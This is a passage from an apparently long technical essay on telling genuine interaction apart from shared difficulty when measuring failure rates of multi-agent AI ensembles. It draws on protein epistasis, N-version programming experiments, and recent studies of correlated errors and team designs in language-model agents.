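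In *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* (2024), Park, Metzger and Thornton replied that the curve had substantially improved the fit in 17 of the 20 data sets. Laboratories infer binding energies from signals such as fluorescence, which have limits of detection, so the inferred energies can have a floor too. In their original article, they had also tested for the problem that worried Dupic and colleagues. When they simulated data with realistic interactions and no curve, the fitted floor and ceiling fell far outside the range of the data and had no effect. This result is reassuring about their S-shaped curve, but less so about more flexible curves.

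The two sides also disagree about what makes an interaction important. In an antibody data set with 16 sites, Dupic and colleagues found five-way interaction terms as large as 0.5 and put the error at about 0.005. That estimate looks too low, because a five-way term combines 32 averages that each have about that much error, which brings the total nearer 0.03. Noise alone is still unlikely to produce a term of 0.5. Park and colleagues say it is contradictory for high-order interactions to be large but explain almost none of the variation, and they blame the way Dupic and colleagues estimated the terms. But a five-way term defined relative to a starting protein applies only to variants with all five mutations, or 1 in 32, so it can be large and still explain very little of the variation.

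A model that explains most of the variation in agent ensembles' failure rates can still be badly wrong about one of them. Suppose it predicts 31 of 32 ensembles perfectly, but the remaining one fails 40 percentage points more often than predicted. If the failure rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the model still explains about 94% of the variation. Park and colleagues looked for badly predicted protein variants and found that, in every data set, at most 2% differed from the pairwise model's prediction by more than a fifth of the measured range. That supports their claim about proteins in general, but a similar result for agents would be less reassuring to a company whose ensemble was one of the exceptions.

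A good fit may not show which description is right. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* reports that a model with specific interactions and a model with a global curve both fitted the same antibody data well. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, showed that widespread specific interactions can themselves generate smooth global patterns, so finding a curve doesn't prove that a single hidden trait produces it.

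The opposite mistake is possible too. An earlier experiment measured all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations separating a red fluorescent protein from a blue one, and found a functional bottleneck: only one or a few paths of single mutations connected the working red proteins to the working blue ones. The researchers attributed the bottleneck to interactions between mutations. In *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits*, Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues (2025) built random landscapes by passing an additive trait through a curve. Bottlenecks were likely when most mutations did almost nothing and a few had large effects. They didn't fit their model to the protein, so its bottleneck may still involve specific interactions, but a bottleneck alone is no longer good evidence of them.

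For proteins, there is at least a physical reason to expect a simple curve. Russo, Husain and Murugan (2024), in *Soft Modes as a Predictive Framework for Low Dimensional Biological Systems*, argue that many biological systems change easily in only a few ways, so different disturbances have similar effects. The equivalent for a group of agents isn't obvious, but a shared time limit might work like this if every weak agent used up more of the shared time.

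### Why four cells can't test the idea

In a two-by-two experiment, you can always find a curve that removes the interaction, unless the interaction is borderline or a crossover. The hidden trait has three parameters (the starting level, the coder's effect and the reviewer's effect) and the bend of the curve adds a fourth, so the model has as many parameters as the experiment has results. A successful fit is therefore not evidence that the trait exists.

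Larger tables can provide evidence against an additive scale. In *Simultaneous conjoint measurement* (1964), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed additive conjoint measurement, a theory of when two factors can have additive effects on some scale, given only the order of the outcomes. Double cancellation, which ruled out an additive scale for Loftus's nine cells, is one of the theory's conditions.

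Here is a table that satisfies it. Coder A with reviewer P has log-odds of failure of −4. Coder B adds 1 and coder C adds 2, while reviewer Q adds 1.5 and reviewer R adds 3:

| | Coder A | Coder B | Coder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer P | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| Reviewer Q | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Reviewer R | 27% | 50% | 73% |

In percentage points, the four corners still have an interaction contrast of 36.

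Now suppose that P and C share a base model, and P overlooks the mistakes that C tends to make, so this pair fails in 30% of runs instead of 12%. There is still no crossover, but the table now fails double cancellation. Q with A fails more often than P with B (8% against 5%), and R with B fails more often than Q with C (50% against 38%). If the effects were additive, R with A would therefore fail more often than P with C, but it fails less often (27% against 30%). Given these three comparisons, no monotone curve can make the effects additive, so at least one pair must have a specific interaction. The test doesn't identify which pair, and we know it is P and C only because we built the table.

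The test is also insensitive. If P and C had failed together in 26% of runs, more than twice the rate in the original table, the nine cells would have passed the test. Nine different failure rates can be ordered in 42 ways when each factor always pushes in the same direction, and only six of those orders violate double cancellation. Two of the three comparisons above also involve gaps of about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 250 runs per cell.

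### A hidden hazard for agents

An evaluator could get a more sensitive test by assuming more about the curve. One proposal is to treat each model as adding a fixed amount to a hidden hazard, depending on the role it fills, and to use a logistic curve to turn the hazard into a failure rate:

hazard = starting level + coder's contribution + reviewer's contribution

failure rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−hazard))

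With the curve fixed this way, the model is ordinary logistic regression without interaction terms. It estimates the scale if the evaluator also fits the floor and ceiling, as Park and colleagues did for proteins. A ceiling below 100% might make sense if some tasks are so easy that even the worst ensemble passes them.

Estimating the scale requires joint runs with at least three models in each role. A three-by-three experiment gives nine failure rates. Fitting the hazard takes five parameters and the floor and ceiling take two more, which leaves only two degrees of freedom for checking the fit. A five-by-five experiment leaves 14. The models should also vary enough for different combinations to reach a similar hazard, such as a good coder with a poor reviewer and a poor coder with a good reviewer. If such pairs fail at clearly different rates, a single hidden hazard can't fully explain the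 failures. Another useful check is whether the fitted model predicts the failure rates of combinations left out of the fit.

When the composition rule is known, it is a better basis for choosing the curve than convention. The fault and miss rates of the original coder and reviewer multiply, so the right curve for them is exponential, not logistic.

A serious objection to all this is that a fitted curve can absorb a real danger. Suppose five agents vote and the group fails if at least three of them do. Strong agents fail on 5% of tasks and weak ones on 60%, independently of one another. The group's failure rate depends on how many of the five are weak:

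| Weak agents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group fails | 0.1% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 26% | 49% | 68% |

If each weak agent added as many percentage points to the failure rate as the first one did, a group with three weak agents would fail about 2% of the time, but it actually fails 26% of the time. However, a model in which each weak agent adds the same amount to a hidden hazard could still reproduce the whole row, given a suitable curve to convert that hazard into a failure rate. An evaluator could then truthfully report that she found no specific interactions, and a reader could easily miss the 20-point jump between two weak agents and three.

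Defenders of the third view can reply that the jump is still there, in the steep part of the curve. That is fair if the evaluator publishes the curve and marks where the deployed group sits on it. The curve may also give some warning. A logistic curve fitted to the first three rates predicts that a group with three weak agents will fail a little under 30% of the time, which is close to the actual rate. For four weak agents, it predicts nearly three quarters, but the actual rate is about half.

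The reply is weaker when performance collapses suddenly. Suppose the agents share a message queue that overflows only when four of them are weak. Results from groups with up to two weak agents would show no sign of the overflow, and a smooth curve fitted to them would miss the threshold. The evaluator has to run groups on both sides of the threshold to find it.

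## Shared errors that look like interaction

Suppose half of the tasks are hard, and two agents each fail on 20% of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones. Over 1,000 tasks, each agent fails 100 times, or 10% of the time. If the failures were unrelated, both agents would fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of tasks, or 10 tasks. But all the failures fall on the 500 hard tasks, where both agents fail 20% × 20% = 4% of the time, producing 20 joint failures, twice the multiplicative expectation.

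Neither agent affects the other in this example. One agent's failure is evidence that the task is hard, but among hard tasks it doesn't make the other agent's failure any more likely. This is shared error, in which agents fail on the same tasks more often than independence implies without influencing one another.

Differences between tasks can even produce a crossover interaction, which no order-preserving change of scale can remove. Suppose two reviewers separately check 1,000 faulty changes, half to a program's login system and half to its database, and a change gets through only if both miss it. A strong reviewer misses 20% of the login faults and none of the database faults, while a weak one misses 10% and 30%, respectively.

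| Reviewers | Login faults missed by both | Database faults missed by both | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong | 20 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 2% |
| One strong, one weak | 10 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 1% |
| Two weak | 5 of 500 | 45 of 500 | 5% |

Replacing one strong reviewer with a weak one halves the failure rate, but replacing the other as well raises it to 5%. The reversal comes entirely from differences in which errors the reviewers miss. So a crossover doesn't show that one agent changes how another behaves, even if the rates are exact.

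### The variance of difficulty

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining their outputs by vote. The method, called N-version programming, relied on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others.

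They imagined a large population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose program would fail on it. If we pick two programs at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Under independence, the joint failure rate would be the square of the average difficulty θ. The actual rate is higher by exactly the variance of θ. In the opening example, θ is 0 for half of the tasks and 0.2 for the rest. Its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.01, so the joint failure rate is 0.1² + 0.01 = 0.02, or 2%.

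Randomly chosen programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. The problem remains even when agents rarely fail. If only 1% of the tasks in the example were hard, each agent would fail on 0.2% of tasks and both would fail on 0.04%, which is 100 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

(The result is an average over many possible pairs. Two particular programs may happen to have no failures in common, just as a fair coin may land heads twice.)

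Shared difficulty also limits how much voting can help. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, no program fails on 99% of the inputs, at most 10% of programs fail on any one input, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cuts failures about a hundredfold, but if the programs failed independently, it would cut them more than a hundred-thousandfold. Voting can even increase failures on inputs where 60% of programs fail, because the majority is usually wrong and adding more programs makes it wrong more often.

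Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived a similar limit for language models. They assumed that each model's errors depend partly on a difficulty that all the models share, and found that simulated errors of this kind resembled those of real models. Even with unlimited models and the best possible way of combining their answers, the error rate can't fall below

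Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where ε is each model's error rate, ρ is the strength of the shared difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is 10% and ρ is 0.3, the floor is about 1%. These are the questions so hard that more than half of the models get them wrong.

### Programs written apart

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested independence directly. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All worked from the same specification and could use any reference books, but they were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same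 faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the separate failure rates that, if the programs failed independently, two or more would fail on the same input about 127 times. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

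The programs ran separately, so they couldn't have affected one another. Every shared fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, which makes it unlikely that the students copied from classmates. The students also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

Programmers can make the same mistake without their programs failing on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of the programs fail. The overlap was larger for two programmers who overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Their mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other, and the first program also failed on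 all 37 of those inputs.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to criticism from some proponents of N-version programming. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding-agent systems and 23 models to write 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the 200-test screening. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, but two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence.

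Using a different agent system reduced shared failures only slightly. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. The most common mistake involved the smallest circle containing three points, which the specification called for. Many programs instead used the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

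Voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 groups of three, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single programs' failures, and without it the single-program average would have been 173. At the 95th percentile, voting hardly helped, with 419 failures instead of 429, because two programs with the same mistake can outvote a correct one.

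In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages. If one program fails F₁ of a problem's T tests and another fails F₂, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average if they failed independently. On ordinary tests, an average of 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than that. Majority votes among five programs passed every test 91% of the time, compared with 88% for single programs. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when the same model wrote all five programs.

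As Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge, the prediction treats all tests as equally hard. They therefore did a separate analysis of edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, and the average z-score for overlap rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Some of that rise may be an artifact, because the same correlation gives a higher z-score when there are more tests, and each problem had about 21 edge-case tests but only 10 ordinary ones.

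### Measuring correlated errors in language models

Studies of correlated error measure different things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

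These percentages don't measure how often models fail on the same questions. Two models could be wrong together as often as independence predicts and still choose the same wrong option whenever both are wrong, perhaps because that option is tempting. Such agreement affects a vote, since wrong models can't form a majority if they all choose different answers, but it doesn't affect an ensemble that fails whenever all its members fail, whatever their answers.

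Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, combine both quantities. They take all the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculate the share in which both give the same wrong answer. They then correct this share for chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

expected = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

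Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and h is how often other models choose the same answer when they are wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time and h is 0.5. The expected share is 0.5 × 0.04/0.36 = 5.6%. If the observed share is 30%, κ is about 0.26, where 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The factor h accounts for tempting wrong answers. But p₁ and p₂ are averages over all questions, so κ still rises when the same questions are hard for both models. A positive κ is evidence that the models' errors are correlated, not that the models would influence each other in a group.

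Tieman and Markou found that they could partly predict κ from text unrelated to the test questions. They collected 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than separately, adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs with less similar responses by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average partial correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship is modest, but five-model ensembles chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable ensembles.

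A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean many fewer joint failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the joint failure rate into two parts:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two models' failures, each scored 0 or 1. In the opening example, ρ is 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.11, which is enough to double the joint failure rate. When error rates are higher, p₁p₂ makes up more of the joint failure rate and correlation matters less.

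Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing a model from another family is a poor substitute for measuring its error rate.

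### Thirty answers worth little more than one

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated errors that belong to the question from errors that belong to a particular answer. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. For each model, an answer's error is the sum of three parts:

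error = overall bias + extra error on this question + remainder

Part of a model's error on a question is the same in every answer it gives to that question, and the rest varies from answer to answer. In teams of up to 30 copies of a model that answered without communicating, the varying parts were almost uncorrelated between teammates on a given question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the shared part accounted for 91% of the variance in errors for the median model.

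If ρ is that share, N answers are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.906, 30 answers are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent answers. Averaging the answers of a 30-member team reduced error by a median of only 1.7% relative to a single agent's. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced error by 74% to 79%.

Different models also tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After removing this trend, Fortuna and Bertalanič still found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models' average errors on each question. They don't claim to know why, but the models may have learned from similar text, or the questions may be misleading. Mistakes in the answer key seem unlikely to be the main cause, since an audit flagged only 5.5% of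 questions.

The correlation between teammates' errors is close to zero on any one question but 0.91 across all questions, so an evaluator who calculated only the second figure might think that the agents had copied one another.

Holding the question fixed isn't quite enough, because teammates also shared a prompt. Some teams used an older prompt and others a revised one. When Fortuna and Bertalanič ignored these differences between runs, teammates' remainders correlated at up to 0.65 for one model, even though its agents had never exchanged a message.

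### Limits on what shared error can explain

Some group failure rates are too high for any pattern of shared error to explain. Here are the possible rates for agents that each fail on 10% of tasks, if being in a group doesn't change how they behave:

| Composition rule | Under independence | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, any failure counts | 19% | 10% | 20% |
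| Two agents, both must fail | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| Majority of three agents | 2.8% | 0% | 15% |

If an ensemble fails whenever at least one member fails, its failure rate can't exceed the sum of its members' rates. If it fails only when every member fails, its failure rate can't exceed the lowest member's rate. Both limits hold for any number of agents, however their failures depend on one another.

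A majority vote of three agents fails only when at least two of them fail. If each agent fails on 10% of tasks, the three have 30 failures per 100 tasks between them, enough for at most 15 group failures. The group reaches this limit if each of the three pairs fails together on a different set of 5 tasks. If the agents failed independently, the group would fail on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of tasks.

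Shared error can explain any observed rate between 2.8% and 15%, because some pattern of overlap would produce it, but it may not be the actual cause. In the hazard-code experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues, the best model never failed on the chemicals with several codes and the middle one failed in 10% of runs, so overlapping errors could have made the vote fail in up to 10% of runs. The vote failed in only 1 of 70 runs, and the cause was a lost call rather than overlapping errors.

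If the group's failure rate is above the limit, at least one agent must have failed more often in the group than alone, provided that the tasks, conditions and composition rule were the same. For example, the translators who exchanged notes on terminology had each spoiled 100 of 1,000 notices alone. Without a change in behaviour, they could have spoiled at most 200 between them, but the team spoiled 300. Working together must therefore have changed their results, regardless of how their separate errors overlapped.

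If an ensemble fails whenever any of its agents fails, shared difficulty lowers its failure rate, as it did for the translators whose errors coincided. Two agents that each fail 10% of the time would give a rate of 19% if their failures were independent, so shared difficulty can't explain a rate above that. A rate between 19% and 20% would require their failures to coincide less often than chance.

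A failure rate within the limits does not rule out interaction. Agents could mislead each other often enough to double a majority vote's failure rate from 3% to 6%, which is still far below the 15% limit. The limits also apply to true failure rates, so an estimate from a few runs may exceed a limit by chance.

All of this requires an answer key. When there isn't one, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking models about pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. This gives a minimum for the rate of shared error, but it misses every case where both models reject the true statement and accept the false one.

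### Adding a common cause by hand

Reliability engineers sometimes build shared error into the prediction instead. In the model that Tunctürk and colleagues use, a fraction γ of the strongest agent's failure probability comes from a common cause that makes all three agents fail at once, and the remaining failures are independent. If three agents each fail on 10% of tasks and γ is 0.2, the common cause accounts for failures on 2% of tasks. Each agent fails independently on 8.2% of the rest, and a majority fails on 3.9% of all tasks, compared with 2.8% without a common cause.

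The step that combines the answers can also fail. If it does so with probability v,

system failure rate = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two agents fail)

so the system can't fail less often than v, however many agents it has.

Tunctürk and colleagues chose γ and v instead of estimating them. With γ at 0 and v at 0.1%, they predicted a system failure rate between 3.6% and 6.2%. The range they fitted to the actual votes was 1.2% to 5.0%. The ranges overlap, but the prediction was too high because the two weaker models never failed together.

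A common cause can't correct an error in this direction, because it can only add joint failures. Raising γ from 0 to 1 moved the upper end of the prediction from 6.2% to 7.2% and left the lower end almost unchanged. The effect was small because the common cause can't account for more failures than the strongest agent has, and GPT-5-mini had none. For the same reason, the model can't properly represent pages where Gemini and Qwen both fail but GPT-5-mini doesn't, which is the kind of shared error that would make this vote fail.

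The comparison is also weaker than a real forecast because the predicted and measured ranges came from the same runs, on only nine chemicals. Tunctürk and colleagues propose estimating γ from agents' disagreements on new requests, which would at least base the estimate of shared error on data.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

A better remedy is to predict the group's failure rate separately for each task. The evaluator runs every agent alone on the tasks the group will attempt, applies the composition rule to each task, and averages the results. In the opening example, this predicts that the agents will fail together on 4% of hard tasks and no easy ones, or 2% overall. If they fail together on 5% of tasks when they work as a group, shared difficulty accounts for 2 points and the other 3 need another explanation. The 10% limit alone would not have revealed those 3 points.

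She can estimate the 2% without knowing in advance which tasks are hard. If each agent attempts every task once, alone, the share of tasks on which both fail is an unbiased but noisy estimate. With 1,000 tasks, she should expect about 20 joint failures, give or take 4 or 5. To reduce the noise, she can have each agent attempt every task five times and compare each of the first agent's runs with each of the second's, which gives 25 pairings per task. Tieman and Markou use five runs per question this way. If the agents are two copies of one model, she needs at least two separate runs per task, because comparing a run with itself would count every failure as a joint failure.

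Fortuna and Bertalanič made this comparison on a much larger scale, with about 350 answers from each model to each question. They built artificial teams by drawing at random from a model's answers to the same question, then compared them with the real teams. At 30 members, the median difference in error was only 0.005 orders of magnitude. The real teammates had not communicated, so this is the result a sound method should give when errors come from shared difficulty rather than influence.

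The main drawback is the number of solo runs required, especially if the evaluator wants to know how hard each task is. Estimating a 20% failure rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 runs per agent on each task. For two agents and 1,000 tasks, that is 120,000 solo runs, not counting the group runs. Repeated runs also can't replace a varied set of tasks, because they add information only about the tasks already in the set.

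Sorting tasks into hard and easy groups takes less work but leaves some shared difficulty behind. Suppose each agent fails on 10% of the tasks in one half of the hard group and 30% in the other half, and that their failures are independent within each half. Each agent fails on 20% of hard tasks overall, so we would expect them to fail together on 4% if their failures were independent across the whole group, but they fail together on 5%. At very low failure rates, even extensive testing may not be enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

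Comparing within tasks doesn't control for causes that affect a whole run. If a server outage interrupts both agents during a group run, they will fail together more often than their solo runs predict, even if neither affects the other. The evaluator can reduce this risk by alternating solo and group runs, keeping the prompts and model versions the same, and recording outages.

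## Solo baselines and failures that only groups can have

Comparing agents on the same tasks controls for shared difficulty, but the evaluator still has to decide what running an agent alone means: whether the agent gets all of the group's information or only one member's share, whether it gets the whole group's budget or one member's, and whether its prompt mentions colleagues.

Suppose three agents answer 1,000 questions about a company's contracts. Each has read a different, partly overlapping set of documents. They discuss every question and then vote, and the majority is wrong on 180 questions, a failure rate of 18%. The evaluator also runs the agents without the group, in several ways. All of these numbers are invented:

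| What "alone" means | Failure rate | The group's 18% is |
|---|---|---|
| The average member | 22% | 4 points lower |
| The best member | 14% | 4 points higher |
| A vote of all three, with no contact | 16% | 2 points higher |
| The same vote, with agents told they are in a group | 19% | 1 point lower |
| The best member with the whole group's token budget | 11% | 7 points higher |
| One agent with all the documents | 8% | 10 points higher |

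The average member's rate is what the company could expect if it picked one of the three at random. A mixed group can beat that rate just by deferring to its strongest member, so beating it is weak evidence that discussion helps.

The best member is a fairer baseline if the company could deploy that agent alone. But an evaluator who picks the best member after seeing the results will tend to underestimate its failure rate. Suppose three agents each have a true failure rate of 20%, make errors independently and attempt 100 tasks. The lowest of their three measured rates will average about 16.6%, so a group that also fails 20% of the time will seem more than 3 points worse than its best member. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the best member on one set of tasks and measuring its failure rate on another.

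The vote without contact keeps the agents, their documents and the composition rule, and removes only the discussion. Computing it task by task also accounts for errors that the agents share. It can't be used when the group writes one joint report, because there is no obvious rule for combining three separate reports.

In the fourth row the agents still have no contact, but their prompt says that they belong to a group. This raises the failure rate of the vote from 16% to 19%, perhaps because each agent expects the others to catch its mistakes. Discussion leads to 10 fewer failures than the vote under the same prompt. It appears to add 20 failures when compared with the plain vote, but that increase comes from the prompt. Matching the prompts is the right way to isolate the effect of discussion, but it leaves out the 3 points that the prompt adds to the failure rate, which will still affect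 a company that deploys the group.

A larger token budget lets one agent reread documents or check its answer, so the fifth row shows whether the company could have spent the same money better. The last row combines the losses from splitting up the documents with the losses from talking about them. It may also describe an agent that the company can't use, for instance if some contracts are confidential to one department.

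### Telling a lone agent that it has company

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) matched the solo prompts to the group prompts. They asked six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to rate their agreement with 90 moral statements from 1 to 7. Some statements were about harming a few people for a greater good, and others were about making sacrifices for strangers. Each model rated every statement 12 times by itself, after reading a prompt that described it as part of a group of agents.

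Groups of six then answered the same statements with the same prompt. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds and could read everything said so far, and the average of their last answers was the group's answer. Some groups had six copies of one model, and others had one copy of each model. Erisken and colleagues also repeated everything with each statement reversed and the scale flipped, so an agent with a consistent view would give the same number both times.

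The first agent to speak in a group hasn't heard from anyone yet, so it should answer like a lone agent. It did in all 12 comparisons (six models and two wordings), with no p-value below 0.2. Any later difference must therefore come from something that happens after the first answer.

The groups differed from the lone agents, though usually not by much. For groups made of one model, six of the 12 comparisons had p-values clearly below 0.05. The size of each difference can be expressed as the chance that a random answer from the side that tends to score higher is higher than a random answer from the other side, counting a tie as half. With no difference, that chance would be 50%. It was between 53% and 58% in five of the six comparisons, and 71% in the sixth, Llama with the reversed statements.

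The tests treat the six agents' final answers as separate observations, although the agents had just spent four rounds converging. This exaggerates the evidence, but the six differences would probably remain significant if each conversation counted once. Missing answers are a bigger problem. Erisken and colleagues excluded empty or off-topic replies, which left only 42% of the Llama groups' final answers to the reversed statements. Llama often replied that the group had already agreed and had nothing more to discuss, which counted as off topic. The largest difference among these groups therefore leaves out many of the agents that had settled on an answer.

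For the mixed groups, the baseline was the six models' pooled solo answers. On statements about harm, the figure was 76%, the largest in the study, but it was 50% when the same statements were reversed. The discussion's effect on the agents' views on harm depended heavily on the wording.

Even with matched prompts, lone agents and group members differed in more than interaction. A lone agent answered once, whereas a group member answered four times with its earlier answers in view. Some models might become more extreme just from rereading their own reasoning. To rule this out, an evaluator could have a lone agent answer four times in a row while seeing only what it had written before.

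(Erisken and colleagues also chose their prompt partly because it led most groups to a single answer within four rounds. The convergence is therefore partly a product of the design, although the direction in which the groups moved is not.)

### Equal budgets and a 17.2-fold error

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four types of team in 260 configurations, using six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every system the same tools, task prompts and reasoning budget to try to prevent teams from gaining an advantage just by using more tokens.

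In an independent team, three agents work without contact and a final step combines their outputs. A centralised team has an orchestrator that hands out work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message each other.

How well the teams did depended on the task. On questions in financial analysis, which are easy to divide up, centralised teams lowered the average failure rate from 65% to 37%. On PlanCraft, the agent makes items in the game Minecraft, and every step changes what is left for the next one. All the teams did worse there:

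| System on PlanCraft | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 43% |
| Hybrid team | 65% |
| Decentralised team | 67% |
| Centralised team | 72% |
| Independent team | 83% |

The teams that communicated failed 22 to 29 points more often than a single agent, but 11 to 18 points less often than a team that didn't communicate. A comparison with only the single agent would suggest that communication caused the extra failures. A plausible reading of both comparisons is that splitting a sequential task among agents that couldn't see each other's work caused most of the harm, and that messages undid some of it.

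The budgets may have been less equal than they sound. Single agents and centralised teams had similar overall success rates, 46.6% and 46.3%, but Kim and colleagues report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams, on whatever unit they used for a success. The centralised teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens. The budgets were evidently matched on reasoning tokens, not on all the tokens a team used.

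The article reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures cannot be ratios of team to single-agent failure rates, although an earlier version of the article defined error amplification as a relative failure probability. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that failed on every task would have only 1.9 times that rate.

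The figures, labelled "trace-level" in the current version, come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' execution traces (the records of what each agent did), with the single agent set at 1.0. Task failure rates differ much less. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams failed 53.7% of the time, almost the same as single agents.

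Some other measures of error also barely differed between independent teams and single agents. The teams' rate of factual errors was only 4.6% higher, and their rate of logical contradictions was 16.8%, within the single agents' range of 12.3% to 18.7%. These results are hard to reconcile with a 17-fold increase, so I would not use the 17.2 to estimate how often a team will fail.

The 17.2 figure also comes from the only team design in which the agents never exchange messages before the final step, so it can't measure agents misleading one another. At most, it reflects mistakes that each agent made separately and nobody checked.

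Comparing groups with solo agents can exaggerate the group's advantage if their token budgets aren't matched. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266. Agents that worked separately, using the same model, found 21. The group found 12.7 times as many flaws, but it used 27 million tokens and the separate agents used 6.5 million, so its advantage per token was about threefold.

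The separate agents also had instructions to look only in each project's core directories, and about half of the group's finds were elsewhere. Counting only the core directories leaves an advantage of about 1.5-fold per token, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable at that point. (The 1.5 is probably a little unfair to the group, because it includes tokens that the group spent searching in other places.)

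This doesn't show that the forum was useless. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw, and the two searches together found 275 flaws, with only 12 in common. But the separate agents lacked both the forum and the freedom to choose where to look, so to find out what the forum contributed, an evaluator would need agents that could search anywhere but couldn't talk to each other.

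### One agent with all the facts

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used the most demanding baseline. They took 32 types of puzzle, such as finding a route through a maze or fitting meetings into people's calendars, and split each one between two agents so that neither half was enough to solve it. They then defined the collaboration tax as

tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of two agents with half each

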